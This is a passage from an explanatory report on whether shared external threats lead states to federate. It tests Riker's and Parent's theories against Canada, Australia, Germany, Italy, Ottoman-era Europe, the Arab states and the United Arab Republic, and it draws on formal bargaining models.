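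French-speaking leaders could therefore expect to lose their equality soon. In Martin's account, they had good reason to make a deal first, accepting seats by population in the central legislature in return for an assembly of their own. A federation of Upper and Lower Canada alone would have given them this, and Martin thinks it was the most likely outcome. The Conservative leader, John A. Macdonald, had a partisan reason to bring in the Atlantic colonies, because their members would offset Upper Canada's. Martin concludes that the coalition that launched the union in June 1864 had two rival schemes, one for the Canadas and one for all of British North America.

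If he is right, neither deadlock nor danger made the larger union necessary. The French Canadians' position still resembles Riker's bargain in that they gave up power at the centre under threat of something worse, but the threat came from voters in the other half of their own province.

### What the union did for defence

Supporters also promised a railway between Quebec and Halifax, the British naval base in Nova Scotia. It had a military purpose as well as a commercial one. The St Lawrence froze every winter, and some of the troops Britain sent during the *Trent* crisis had to cross New Brunswick by sleigh. Martin argues in *Britain and the Origins of Canadian Confederation, 1837–67* (1995) that the colonies could have built the railway without uniting, and that it was of doubtful use anyway. He is probably too confident about the first point, because the governments agreed in 1862 to build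 the line together and the deal collapsed when Canada withdrew.

His most damaging finding for Riker is that federation had "almost nothing to offer by way of improvement in local defence", in a passage reproduced in *Arguments for Confederation Were Misleading* (2018). He considers it equally irrelevant to expansion in the west, which also weakens any attempt to explain the union as an opportunity to seize territory. The military gain was small because the union put the same soldiers and militia under a new government, and the colonies still relied on Britain to deter an American army many times larger than any they could raise.

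A defender of Riker's 1964 book could fairly reply that politicians act on what they believe, and that many Canadians believed union would make them safer. The reply does not work for his 1975 version, which requires a threat that only a bigger government can forestall. The bigger government created in 1867 could not have stopped an American invasion. The British Empire might have, and it was already committed to trying.

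American power did influence events indirectly, by giving Britain a reason to promote a Canadian union that could take over more of its own defence. British ministers worried about the cost of garrisons and about facing crises in several parts of the world at once. According to *The American Civil War and the British Imperial Dilemma*, they favoured a larger colonial government because it would feel more responsible for its own protection. It would handle defence on land, while Britain would continue to supply sea power. *Intra-Imperial Aspects of Britain's Defence Question, 1870-1900* records that by March 1873 a minister could tell Parliament that the self-governing colonies had taken over their local defence. British troops stayed only at imperial fortresses such as Halifax.

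Canada's union was not wholly voluntary either. Nova Scotia's legislature agreed to union without an election on the question. In September 1867, two months after the federation began, opponents of union won 18 of the province's 19 seats in the new Canadian parliament. They asked the British government to release Nova Scotia, but it refused.

### Australia's weaker threat

The six Australian colonies had no powerful neighbour on land. They worried about Germany, which took north-eastern New Guinea in 1884, and about France, which held New Caledonia and wanted the New Hebrides. In the 1890s they began to worry about Japan too, after it defeated China. None of these powers was threatening to invade Australia.

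In 1964 Riker conceded that "the recognised military need is not so obvious" as in most other federations, but insisted that military concerns were "probably crucial" to completing the union. In 1975 he wrote that "there was an external military threat, but it was probably weaker" than in the cases he had already discussed. Burgess, who quotes both passages, sees this hesitation as a poor foundation for a general theory.

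Defence concerns helped start the movement for Australian federation. In 1889 a British general, James Bevan Edwards, inspected the colonies' forces and recommended putting them under a single command. Henry Parkes, the premier of New South Wales, used the report that October to call for a national parliament. The colonies also had no foreign policy, so they had to persuade London to act against France or Germany, and federalists argued that London would listen more readily to one government than to six.

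The specialists whom Burgess cites nevertheless put other motives first. Geoffrey Sawer thought the expected economic advantages mattered more than worries about defence. The colonies charged customs duties on one another's goods, and the 1901 constitution abolished these duties. Brian Galligan called the danger from Japan and Germany "only a partial cause" and ranked it below economic and nationalistic reasons. J. D. B. Miller treated concern about defence as one influence among several. Sawer thought the colonies chose a federation because most of them had governed themselves for about half a century and their people did not want to dissolve them into a single unit.

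The referendums of 1899 support these judgements. Queensland was the colony closest to New Guinea, and in 1883 it had tried to annex the island's eastern half to keep Germany out. If fear of foreign powers had decided the votes, support for federation should have been especially strong there. But about 55 per cent of Queensland's voters supported it, compared with 94 per cent in Victoria, whose manufacturers wanted open markets in the other colonies.

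New Zealand shared Australia's anxieties about Germany and France in the Pacific and sent delegates to the 1891 convention that drafted a federal constitution, but it never joined the federation. In 1887 it had agreed with the Australian colonies to help pay for a British naval squadron in their waters, which dealt with the danger from the sea without requiring a common government.

Canada and Australia each had some foreign power to fear, so neither clearly disproves Riker's claim that such a threat is necessary. But almost any union can be made to fit the theory in that loose sense, so Australia's fit is weak evidence for it. Both countries fail the stricter test of whether the danger called for a bigger government. They are also limited evidence about what sovereign states would do, because the colonies had never controlled their own foreign policy, and a colony that already depended on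 the British navy gave up much less security by joining a federation than an independent state would.

### Germany by war and treaty

Germany's states had been independent and had long faced a common threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, 39 of them formed the German Confederation of 1815, a mutual defence league aimed mainly at France. Fear of France held the league together for half a century but did not turn it into a state. Its two strongest members, Austria and Prussia, each wanted to lead it, and each could block the other.

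Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, ended the stalemate in 1866 by going to war with Austria. Bavaria, Saxony, Hanover and most of the other larger states fought on Austria's side, and Prussia beat them all in seven weeks. It annexed Hanover, Hesse-Kassel, Nassau and the free city of Frankfurt. Saxony kept its king but had to join a new North German Confederation under Prussian leadership. Despite its name, the Confederation was a federation, with an elected parliament and a common army.

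In 1866 the German states fought one another, and Prussia annexed Hanover after defeating it. France had little to do with this. Riker's expansion condition requires leaders who want to gain territory without using force, and Bismarck fits that description poorly.

The danger from France became important south of the river Main, where Bavaria, Württemberg, Baden and part of Hesse remained outside the new federation. Napoleon III, the French emperor, wanted compensation for Prussia's gains, and in August 1866 he demanded land on the Rhine that included Bavarian territory. Bismarck used this demand in his talks with the southern governments. Bavaria, Württemberg and Baden signed secret alliances that placed their armies under Prussian command in a war, but they did not merge with Prussia. In the south's 1868 elections to the German customs union's parliament, Bavaria and Württemberg elected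 majorities opposed to closer union.

In July 1870 France declared war on Prussia after a quarrel over a Prussian prince's candidacy for the Spanish throne. Bismarck had helped provoke the declaration by publishing a shortened, more insulting account of a conversation between the Prussian king and the French ambassador. The southern states honoured their alliances. After the German victory at Sedan in September, they negotiated entry into the federation and signed treaties in November.

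These treaties look like a federal bargain. Bavaria kept command of its own army in peacetime, its postal service, its railways and its tax on beer. Its lower house approved the treaty in January 1871 by 102 votes to 48, two more than the required two-thirds. But by then the German princes had already proclaimed the Prussian king emperor at Versailles, and the other south German states had all joined. Bavaria could legally have refused, but it would have stood alone beside a state with several times its population, which also led the customs union on which its trade depended.

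### Italy by annexation

Austria plays a similar part in accounts of Italian unification, but it was not a common enemy of the Italian governments. It ruled Lombardy and Venetia directly. The rulers of Tuscany, Modena and Parma were relatives or clients of the Austrian emperor, and they relied on his army to protect them from their own subjects. Piedmont, in the north-west, was the only large Italian state with a strong interest in expelling Austria, which it had fought and lost to in 1848 and 1849.

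Count Cavour, Piedmont's prime minister, concluded that he needed a foreign ally. At a secret meeting in 1858, he and Napoleon III of France planned a war against Austria. They also agreed that Italy would become a confederation of several states with the pope as its president. Piedmont gained Lombardy in the war of 1859. Revolts had meanwhile driven out the rulers of the central duchies, and in March 1860 voters there approved annexation by Piedmont. France took Savoy and Nice in return.

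The south fell even faster. In May 1860 Giuseppe Garibaldi landed in Sicily with about a thousand volunteers to overthrow the Kingdom of the Two Sicilies, which governed Sicily and the southern mainland. By September he was in Naples. Cavour sent the Piedmontese army through the pope's territory to take control before Garibaldi could march on Rome. In October southerners on the mainland voted on whether they wanted Italy "one and indivisible" under Piedmont's king. They voted in public, with the victors' soldiers present, and the official count was 1,302,064 for and 10,312 against.

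By October 1860, no southern government was in a position to bargain over terms. The outside military threat to the king in Naples came from Garibaldi and Piedmont, who would have been his partners in any union against a common threat. Italy acquired Venetia in 1866 by fighting alongside Prussia, and Rome in 1870 after France withdrew its garrison for the war with Germany.

Danger from Austria and France contributed to both German and Italian unification by giving Prussia and Piedmont reasons to expand and helping them recruit allies. This differs from the shared fear in Parent's argument, because no group of equally threatened governments agreed to merge in either country.

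### Why Germany became federal and Italy did not

In *Structuring the State* (2006), the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt asks why Germany became a federation and Italy a unitary state when they had unified under similar conditions. Both unified within roughly the same decade, each under the leadership of a monarchy that was stronger than its neighbours, and both had to contend with old regional loyalties and foreign powers. Yet the Germany of 1871 was a federation of 25 states, while Italy was governed through centrally appointed prefects.

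Riker's theory suggests that a leader who can conquer will do so, and one who cannot will offer a federal deal. Germany, which became federal, and Italy, which became unitary, fit this badly. Prussia had about three-fifths of the new empire's population and had just beaten the other large states in battle, so it should have been able to impose a unitary state. Piedmont had about a fifth of Italy's people and should have had to compromise.

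A lack of federalist ideas doesn't explain Italy's centralized state either. Italy had a strong federalist tradition, which included Catholic writers and republicans such as Carlo Cattaneo. Cavour had been willing to consider a confederation, and in 1861 his interior minister, Marco Minghetti, drew up a plan for self-governing regions. Parliament did not adopt it, and in 1865 the government extended Piedmont's administrative system to the whole country.

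Ziblatt argues that the outcome depended on how well the absorbed states could govern. He calls this their infrastructural capacity, which is their ability to collect taxes, keep order, raise soldiers and get their laws obeyed. A capable state can negotiate a union and keep its promises. It can also go on governing afterwards, so the leading state gains territory without having to run it. If the smaller state cannot do these things, the leading state gets no revenue from leaving it in place and may face a rebellion, so the leading state's officials will take over the work.

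Ziblatt supports this by comparing the states before they unified. By the 1860s, most German states had constitutions, parliaments and professional civil services. In Italy, only Piedmont had kept the constitution it adopted in 1848. He also compares how much revenue the states raised per head, how many men they conscripted, and what roads and schools they had built. The German states were fairly similar on these measures, while the Italian states varied widely. Around the time of unification, about nine in ten primary-age children were enrolled at school in Piedmont, but fewer than two in ten were in the Two Sicilies.

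Events in southern Italy fit Ziblatt's argument well. The Bourbon monarchy's army and police gave way before a small force of volunteers, and Cavour's officials found little administration to govern through. Within a few years the new kingdom had around 100,000 soldiers in the south, fighting brigands and rebels. In Germany, the imperial government had hardly any local officials. It left the states to administer most federal laws and collect direct taxes, and it asked them for annual contributions to its budget. The American Congress had depended on similar contributions in the 1780s, with miserable results. The German states paid, which illustrates what Ziblatt means by capacity.

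Other cases are harder for him to explain. Prussia abolished Hanover even though it had a functioning administration. Tuscany and Lombardy were much better governed than the south, yet neither became a member state in an Italian federation. Lombardy had been an Austrian possession with no government of its own to bargain, and Tuscany had lost its grand duke. These cases suggest that a capable administration is not enough, and that a state also needs a ruler still in office who can demand concessions in return for joining. In Germany, Bismarck decided in 1866 which rulers would stay in office.

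Ziblatt's argument also explains only the form a union took, not why Prussia and Piedmont set out to expand. Foreign danger could still have caused unification, but by his argument it cannot explain why Germany became federal and Italy unitary, since both faced comparable threats.

### A game with three players

The McDonald and Galambos model discussed earlier can help show how a foreign threat changes what a weaker state will accept. In the model, state A may offer state B a merger, and state C decides whether to attack after seeing B's answer. Each state knows the others' resources and aims, so A and B can predict what C will do.

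The game can end in four ways: everyone stays independent and at peace, A and B merge peacefully, C fights B alone, or C fights the union. Each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the total military strength. War destroys part of every participant's population, and the winner governs the losers and taxes them at a rate it chooses.

In the earlier invented example, A and B had 1,000 people each, and independence was worth 1,000 to B and union 880. Suppose C has 5,000 people and taxes itself at 30 per cent, as A and B do. It would tax conquered people at 90 per cent, while A and B would tax theirs at 40. In a war, everyone loses 1 per cent of their people. On the scale of political aims, which runs from 0 to 1, A is at 0, B at 0.2 and C at 1. Each has capital of 1.

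B alone has a strength of 300 against C's 1,500, or one chance in six. If B wins, the result is worth about 1,073 to it, and if it loses, about 178. A war is therefore worth

(1/6) × 1,073 + (5/6) × 178 ≈ 327.

If B stays alone, C gains by attacking it, since peace is worth 5,000 to C and the attack about 5,096. Attacking the union, whose strength is 700, is worth only about 4,899, so C leaves the union in peace. B therefore gets 880 if it joins the union and 327 if it stays out and is attacked, so it joins.

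The threat also makes union more likely by making B, the weaker side, accept worse terms. Without C, B would join only if A taxed it at 20 per cent or less, which is lower than the rate A charges its own people. With C ready to attack, B would accept 80 per cent, because union on those terms would still be worth 640. A cannot bargain in this model, since chance sets its tax rate before the game starts, but A would gain if it could.

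McDonald and Galambos created 70,875 artificial systems of states, which differed in features such as average tax rates and the cost of war, and played the game 100 times in each. A and B merged peacefully in 6 per cent of the games, but in only 2 per cent when B had to decide without considering C. In a further 4.6 per cent of the games, A and B merged and then fought C. The ratio of at least 2.5 to 1 reported earlier comes from these rates.

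The same figures suggest that a threat is not sufficient for union. In about 35 per cent of the games, C was ready to attack B if B stood alone, yet A and B merged in only about a fifth of those. Usually B chose to fight alone because A demanded too much, and sometimes A made no offer because it did not want to join B's war. Where B was safe on its own, mergers happened about 5 per cent of the time, so a threat made union about four times as likely in this artificial world.

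Some conditions weakened the effect. As states' average tax rate rose from about 5 to 35 per cent, mergers under threat of war fell from 13.7 to 5.3 per cent of games, because more states could defend themselves. Costlier wars and wider political differences also made mergers less common. All these percentages depend on the range of imaginary states that McDonald and Galambos chose, so the direction of each effect is more reliable than its size.

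### The south German states in 1870

McDonald and Galambos do not apply their model to any historical union. This report applies it to Germany, with Prussia and its northern federation as A, the southern states as B, and France as C.

The model works best for the years before the war. Baden bordered France, its government wanted to join the northern federation, and in February 1870 Bismarck turned down a proposal to admit it. This matches the structure of an outcome that McDonald and Galambos call the trilateral status quo, in which C does not want to attack B alone but would fight a union of A and B, so A withholds an offer that B would have accepted. French hostility to any Prussian advance across the Main was one of Bismarck's reasons for caution, and so helped keep Germans apart, though he also worried about the reaction in Bavaria.

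The model fits events less well from July 1870. In the model, A and B merge first and C then decides whether to attack. But France attacked Prussia first, the southern states fought as Prussia's allies, and they merged with it only after the main French armies had surrendered. The model lets A and B join forces against C only by merging, whereas the southern states had done so through the alliances of 1866. Southern leaders still had something to fear in November, because France had not yet made peace and would probably want revenge. But they had just seen that an alliance was enough to meet the danger.

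The treaties also gave Bavaria much more than B ever gets in the model. B loses all say over its army and its people pay higher taxes than A's, while Bavaria kept its own troops and several of its own taxes. Bavaria may have got more because it bargained after the worst danger had passed, and the model implies that a state under less threat will hold out for more. Ziblatt would point instead to Bavaria's king, parliament and administration, which could go on governing the country. The model can't capture that explanation because B must either stay independent or be absorbed completely, with no option of joining a federation.

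## Shared enemies without lasting union: Europe facing the Ottomans and the Arab states after 1948

A shared threat is not enough to unite states, even when it lasts for decades. The rulers of Christian Europe faced the Ottoman Empire for more than two centuries without merging their states. The Arab states fought Israel repeatedly after 1948 and did not merge either, although Egypt and Syria formed a union that lasted three and a half years.

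### Did the Ottomans stop Europeans fighting one another?

Ottoman armies took Constantinople in 1453 and Belgrade in 1521, destroyed Hungary's army at Mohács in 1526 and besieged Vienna in 1529. Western Christians were splitting at the same time. Martin Luther began his protest against the Catholic Church in 1517, and several German princes soon adopted his reforms. Historians have suggested since at least the 1950s that the Ottomans kept Catholic rulers from crushing Protestantism while it was still weak. The economist Murat Iyigun tested this idea in *Luther and Suleyman* (2008) with data on violent conflicts between 1401 and 1700.

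In an earlier draft, *Ottoman Conquests and European Ecclesiastical Pluralism* (2006), Iyigun describes his main source, Peter Brecke's Conflict Catalog, which lists recorded conflicts that killed at least 32 people. For each year, Iyigun counted the wars, uprisings and civil wars that began among Europeans, and the conflicts between the Ottomans and European powers. He then used a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of infrequent events, to estimate how conflicts with the Ottomans affected the number of conflicts among Europeans. He allowed for population, Ottoman wars elsewhere, the previous year's conflicts and long-term trends.

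Iyigun estimated that Ottoman campaigns around 1500 reduced the number of new conflicts among Europeans by about 25 per cent and the number of longer-running ones by more than 15 per cent. Each Ottoman campaign also shortened European conflicts by more than half.

The *Chapter 6 Appendix* to his later book gives enough detail to follow the first of these estimates. In the simplest regression there, one more Ottoman conflict in Europe changes the logarithm of the expected number of new European conflicts by

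−0.562 + 0.0029 × (year − 1400).

For 1500, the estimated effect is −0.272, or about 24 per cent fewer conflicts. Europe had around 1.5 new conflicts a year, so roughly one conflict was avoided for every three Ottoman campaigns. The effect disappears by about 1593, two decades after a Christian fleet destroyed most of the Ottoman navy at Lepanto.

The evidence on religious wars is weaker. Iyigun estimates that an Ottoman campaign reduced the number of new wars between Catholics and Protestants by 25 to 40 per cent. But only one of his six regressions is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and two more pass a looser test. He had few wars to count. They were the Schmalkaldic War in Germany, the Thirty Years' War, the French Wars of Religion, two later Huguenot risings in France and a war in Transylvania.

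European wars could also have caused Ottoman campaigns, since a sultan had good reason to invade while his enemies were fighting one another. Iyigun replies, reasonably, that this would make Ottoman campaigns coincide with more European wars, so the true calming effect would be larger than his estimate. But the effect is hard to see without statistical adjustment. In the 2006 draft, the simple correlation between Ottoman campaigns and European conflicts from 1451 to 1600 was only −0.095. When Iyigun averaged his data over five-year periods, the effect of Ottoman campaigns in Europe was no longer significant. This may be entirely because he had far fewer observations in that test, but it would also fit with the campaigns mostly postponing European wars.

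### Why less fighting did not become union

Rulers can stop fighting one another without cooperating, because an army on the Danube cannot also fight in Saxony. Iyigun's own explanation is similar. As Rubin (2015) summarises it in a review of Iyigun's book *War, Peace and Prosperity in the Name of God*, Catholic rulers were holding off the Ottomans with resources they needed to suppress Protestantism.

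Iyigun's 2006 draft includes a model of three countries in a row, each able to attack only its neighbours. If the country at one end becomes much stronger than the others, it attacks the one in the middle. The country at the far end does best to stay out of the war and save its money, though it may send the middle country some help because it will have to face whoever wins. Iyigun rules out an alliance between the two weaker countries because, once they had beaten the common enemy, the stronger partner would gain by attacking the other and cannot make a binding promise not to. Merging would remove the need for such promises, but a ruler who could not trust his neighbour as an ally would be unlikely to give that neighbour control of his army.

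Ferdinand of Austria, a Habsburg, claimed the Hungarian crown after Mohács, and his lands lay directly between Sultan Suleiman and the German princes. Princes on the Rhine were hundreds of miles from the frontier and could let Austria absorb the attacks. The Ottomans did not threaten these rulers equally, so Parent would not expect them to unite.

Some of the people most exposed to the Ottomans did accept a common ruler. In January 1527, four months after Mohács, Croatia's nobles elected Ferdinand king in return for help defending themselves. This looks like Riker's bargain, and Croatia kept its own assembly and laws. But in Hungary, many nobles chose János Szapolyai instead. When Ferdinand attacked him, Szapolyai turned to Suleiman for protection.

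Francis I of France considered the Habsburgs a greater danger than the Ottomans. Ferdinand's brother, the emperor Charles V, ruled Spain and the Netherlands, so Habsburg lands lay on several sides of France. Francis made a treaty with Suleiman in 1535, and in 1543 French and Ottoman forces attacked Nice, which belonged to Charles's ally, the Duke of Savoy. Iyigun notes that other Christian courts disapproved strongly and that their pressure helped push Francis to make peace with Charles. Religious solidarity had some influence but did not prevent the alliance. In the late fifteenth century, even Popes Innocent VIII and Alexander VI had taken money from Sultan Bayezid II to hold captive his brother Cem, a rival for the throne.

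The Protestant princes in Germany were willing to fight the Ottomans, but they came to demand religious concessions in return. In the summer of 1526 Ferdinand asked the Diet, the assembly of the Holy Roman Empire, for help in saving Hungary. Its members refused to discuss this until they had dealt with the religious question, and Ferdinand gave way. During the siege of Vienna in 1529, Protestants sent help without setting conditions, which broadly fits the common-enemy argument. According to the historian Stephen Fischer-Galati, whom Iyigun quotes, they never did so again. In 1532 they obtained a religious truce in exchange for troops.

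Charles obtained an armistice with the Ottomans in 1545 and went to war with the Protestant princes the following year. He defeated them, but his victory did not last. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg allowed each prince to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his own territory. If Iyigun is right, Ottoman pressure had given the Protestants time to become too strong to suppress, and the common enemy helped make Germany's divisions permanent.

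### The Arab League and the war of 1948

Arab states had a better basis for union than Christian Europe because most of their people spoke the same language and a popular movement wanted to unite them in one state. Dawisha (2003) recounts in *Arab Nationalism in the Twentieth Century* that when people asked the nationalist writer Sati al-Husri how seven Arab states could have lost the war of 1948–49 to Israel alone, as they often did, he answered that they lost because they were seven separate states.

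Arab governments founded the Arab League in March 1945, three years before Israel declared independence, so Israel was not the original reason for it. They were, however, already worried about the future of Palestine, which was under British rule. The League's charter required members to respect one another's systems of government, and council decisions that were not unanimous bound only the members that accepted them. These rules protected Arab rulers from one another. The conflict with Israel later gave the League a military purpose, and in 1950 its members began signing a mutual defence treaty, but they kept separate armies and governments.

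In May 1948 Egypt, Transjordan, Iraq, Syria and Lebanon sent troops to fight the new state of Israel. King Abdullah of Transjordan wanted the Arab parts of Palestine for himself, and Egypt supported a rival Palestinian government in Gaza. When Israel attacked the Egyptian army in October, Abdullah's army did little to help. Israel's four Arab neighbours signed separate armistices in 1949, and Abdullah annexed the West Bank the following year.

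Egypt and Iraq also competed to lead the Arab world. In February 1955 Iraq joined the Baghdad Pact, a military alliance that included Turkey and Britain. Egypt's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, thought the pact would isolate his country. Each government paid opposition groups to overthrow the other. According to Schwartz, when Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal in 1956, Iraq's leaders congratulated him in public because the move was so popular. In private, the prime minister, Nuri al-Said, urged Britain to "hit, hit now, and hit hard". Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt that autumn.

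Union itself threatened many Arab rulers. Iraq's leaders had long hoped to absorb Syria, and they were involved in Syrian coups in 1949 and 1954. Syrian politicians who wanted to keep their country independent had reason to fear Iraq as well as Israel.

The danger from Israel became more evenly shared in June 1967, when Israel took Sinai from Egypt, the Golan Heights from Syria and the West Bank from Jordan in six days. In 1971 voters in Egypt, Syria and Libya approved a federation, but it never became a working state. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel as allies in 1973. *Egyptian-Syrian Relations after the Declaration of the Establishment of the State* (2022) traces how their aims then diverged, as Egypt turned to problems at home while Syria held out for all the lost territory. Egypt made a separate peace with Israel in 1979.

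The Arab states are a harder case for Parent than sixteenth-century Europe, because at least three of them had suffered badly from the same enemy and had no reason to expect it to disappear. He could reply that they wanted their land back but did not fear for their survival, so an alliance was enough. That may be right, but it again depends on how intense a threat must be to cause unification, which his theory leaves vague.

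States may also share an enemy that none of them regards as its main one. MERIP's *Regional Responses to the Rise of ISIS* (2015) describes a later example, the jihadist group ISIS, which held territory in Syria and Iraq and claimed attacks in seven other countries of the region. It was not necessarily the top security priority for any of them, and their responses were scattered and often inconsistent.

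### How Syria asked for union

Arab leaders often proposed union, but only two of the 17 schemes that the political scientist Malik Mufti counted got beyond talks (Foldy 2014, *Habitus, Charisma, and Hysteresis in the United Arab Republic*). Mufti argues that before 1967 the leaders of weak states used these schemes to protect themselves from enemies at home as well as abroad. This explains the United Arab Republic of Egypt and Syria, the most important of the schemes, better than fear of Israel does.

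Syria had three military coups in 1949 and another in 1954. In the summer of 1957 it signed an economic agreement with the Soviet Union, expelled three American diplomats over a CIA plot to overthrow its government, and appointed a communist sympathiser, Afif al-Bizri, head of the army. The United States and several of Syria's neighbours concluded that it was about to become a Soviet satellite. Turkey massed 50,000 troops on the border, and an American fleet moved to the Syrian coast. When it was clear that nobody would invade, Nasser sent 2,000 soldiers as a gesture of support, which made him even more popular in Syria.

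The main campaigners for union were the Ba'ath, a socialist and Arab nationalist party with 20 of the 142 seats in Syria's parliament. They believed in Arab unity and thought Egypt could deter Syria's foreign enemies. They were also afraid of the communists, whose prestige had risen after the Soviet Union backed Syria in the crisis. In November 1957 the Ba'ath and other parties boycotted local elections that they expected the communists to do well in, or even win. The Ba'ath also worried that a communist attempt to seize power would give right-wing politicians an excuse to take over and move Syria towards the West. As Nasser's natural allies, they hoped to gain more power in a union than they could win at the polls.

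In December they drafted a plan for a federation in which Syria and Egypt would keep their own parliaments. According to Dawisha, the communists tried to outbid them by demanding a complete merger, which they were sure Nasser would refuse. On 11 January 1958 Bizri and 14 other officers flew to Cairo to ask for union, without telling any Syrian politician until they had landed. Syria's president, Shukri al-Quwatly, called it a military coup.

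Nasser had said for years that the time was not right for union, and he had never visited Syria. His advisers warned him that the two countries had different political systems and currencies, and that Israel lay between them. But the officers told him that Syria would collapse without union, and some hinted that it might fall to the communists. Nasser had also built his reputation on Arab unity and could not easily turn down a country that was asking for it. The political scientist Michael Barnett, whose account Foldy discusses, calls this "symbolic entrapment" and applies the phrase to the Syrian leaders as well.

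Nasser insisted on a complete merger, with no political parties and no role for the Syrian army in politics. The Syrian cabinet drafted a federal alternative, which he rejected. The Ba'ath did not want to dissolve their party, but they had promised the public a union. Bizri later said of anyone who might have refused that "the people would tear their heads off". Country Studies' *Egypt and the Arab World* adds that the Syrians also agreed because they expected to play a large part in running the new state.

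On 31 January, officers put the cabinet on a plane to Cairo. Bizri reportedly told reluctant ministers that the only other road led to Mezza, a notorious prison. The two governments proclaimed the United Arab Republic the next day. In a referendum on 21 February, the official vote in favour was over 99 per cent in both countries. One Syrian opponent, Khalid al-Azm, alleged that officials had stuffed ballot boxes, but Dawisha has no doubt that the great majority of Syrians supported the union. On 24 February, Nasser went to Damascus for the first time, and crowds camped outside his residence for a week.

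Other Arab rulers did not welcome the union as a defence against Israel. The kings of Iraq and Jordan feared that Nasser's supporters would overthrow them, so they formed a rival Arab Union two weeks after the merger. It ended in July 1958, when Iraqi officers killed their king and abolished the monarchy.

### Why Syria left

Nasser governed Syria from Cairo much as he governed Egypt. He introduced Egyptian-style land reform and tightened state control of the economy, which alienated landowners and merchants. Egyptian officers took important posts in the Syrian army. Ba'ath leaders had dissolved their party but gained little influence in return, and their ministers resigned in December 1959. In July 1961 Nasser nationalised banks and large companies. Syrian officers seized Damascus on 28 September and declared Syria independent. Nasser sent paratroopers but then called off the operation.

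Egyptian Streets' *Why Did the United Arab Republic Fail* (2022) mainly blames the union's failure on a centralised and unequal system of government. EBSCO's *Syria and Egypt Form the United Arab Republic* likewise emphasises Egyptian dominance, along with a series of resignations by senior Syrian officials. Foldy's explanation is compatible with both. He argues that Nasser thought his policies were sensible because they had worked in Egypt, but they clashed with what Syrians were used to. As the new state took more control over their lives, fewer Syrians accepted it as their own.

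By 1961 some of the dangers that had pushed Syria into the union with Egypt had also receded. Turkey was no longer threatening to invade, and Nasser had suppressed the Syrian communists. Iraq had left the Baghdad Pact, though its new rulers were also hostile to Nasser. Israel was as much an enemy as it had been in 1958, but this shared threat did not keep Egypt and Syria together. Their split counts against Riker's rule that federations break up only when no significant threat remains, although he could answer that the United Arab Republic was never a federation.

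### Should Parent have counted this union?

Parent left the United Arab Republic out of his sample because it was a union "between unequals". He reasons that a small state absorbed by a large one cannot have had a real choice. Egypt had more than five times as many people as Syria.

Schwartz objects that whether anyone used coercion is a question of fact, which a difference in size cannot settle. Syria, the weaker state, asked for the union, and Egypt hesitated. Neither was prepared to use military or economic pressure to force the other, so either could have refused, though refusing would have hurt it politically. He is right about relations between the two governments. It is harder to say that Syria's government consented, because its own officers had threatened ministers with prison, but this coercion did not come from Egypt.

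If Parent's rule removes unions between unequal states, the remaining unions are more likely to involve states with similar fears, so symmetry will look more necessary than it is. He also does not seem to apply the rule consistently. His sample includes the union of Sweden and Norway, which began in 1814 after Sweden invaded Norway, a country with less than half Sweden's population.

Schwartz also criticizes Parent's claim that "only" security deficiencies, meaning weakness against other states, cause states to unify. He argues that Syria united with Egypt partly because of threats at home, and that politicians in both countries acted partly to protect or increase their own power. One such case is enough to disprove the "only" in Parent's claim, but it does not show that states would unite without any outside danger, because Syria had just faced Turkish troops on its border. Schwartz accepts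 that outside threats mattered and that the 1957 crisis helps explain the timing, as Parent's theory predicts. He says he cannot tell which motive mattered most.

Parent could reply that the case supports him, because the union lacked the right kind of threat and failed within four years. The threat it faced was neither symmetrical nor, for the most part, lasting. In its simplest form this defence is weak, because Parent set out to explain why states unite, not how long their unions last. His own sample includes Gran Colombia, which broke up after about twelve years.

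The reply is stronger if it connects the unequal threat to the collapse. Schwartz argues that Egypt could demand tough terms because it needed the union less than Syria did. Terms that a weaker state accepts under threat, as in McDonald and Galambos's model, may become intolerable once the danger passes, as Syria's did. Schwartz did not study the break-up, so his article doesn't rule this out. But Parent would then be claiming only that symmetrical threats produce lasting unions, and he would have to explain why Sweden and Norway, which were unequal from the start, stayed together for 91 years.

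## Western Europe from the failed defence community of 1954 to rearmament in 2026

Egypt and Syria formed a union and abandoned it years before they attacked Israel as allies in 1973. Most states that share an enemy never attempt anything closer than an alliance. *Federations*, Fenna's (2012) review of a book by Chad Rector, suggests why. A federation may make its members richer or safer, but in principle they can get the same benefits more easily from alliances and customs unions, so it is hard to see why a state would ever give up its independence to join one.

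Western Europe is a good place to study whether a common threat leads states to unify, because six of its governments came close to merging most of their armies. They signed a treaty to do so in 1952, but two years later they settled for an alliance with the United States.

### When a federation is worth its price

*Alliances Versus Federations*, by Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook, compares the two in a formal model. Each state starts with economic resources, which it values for their own sake, and military resources, which matter only for making or resisting threats. It can give up some of its wealth for more weapons. An alliance must be self-enforcing, meaning that it lasts only while its members find it in their interest to keep it. A federation has a central government that can make its members do their part.

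Niou and Ordeshook assume that states federate if and only if two conditions hold. First, alliances must fall short, either because no stable set of alliances exists or because all the states would prefer another set that they could not sustain. Second, every member must gain more from the union than it loses in sovereignty. They measure each state's gain relative to its security value, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do.

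In an invented example, two neighbouring countries each have an income of 100 and face the same powerful enemy. Alone, each must spend 40 on defence, which leaves 60. If they form an alliance and both keep their promises, each needs to spend only 25, which leaves 75. But a country that spends only 10 and relies on its partner's army ends up with 80, while the partner, which has spent 25 and is now in danger, ends up with 40. If both skimp, they will probably lose a war, and each can expect only 45. Each country does better by skimping whatever the other does, so neither can rely on the alliance. A common government that collected 25 from each would leave them both with 75. Union is therefore better than standing alone if each country values its independence at less than 15.

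Now suppose the enemy would attack as soon as either ally skimped, leaving that ally with 50 instead of 80. Both countries would then keep their promises without anyone forcing them. The alliance would give each 75 and leave them independent, so they would have no reason to merge, however frightening the enemy was.

In a middle case, a looser alliance in which each country spends 35 and keeps 65 might hold together when the better one would not. Federation is still possible, because both countries would prefer 75. But a government that could count on 65 would presumably join only if it valued the independence it would lose at less than 10.

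Niou and Ordeshook's conditions are assumptions, and nobody can directly measure how much a government loses by giving up sovereignty. A historian could always decide afterwards that the loss had been too great, and the same kind of circularity weakens Parent's argument. But the model adds to Riker's theory by implying that the same threat can produce a union in one place and an alliance in another, depending on whether governments can trust their allies. Union should become more attractive when governments begin to doubt an ally.

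### Allies who distrust each other

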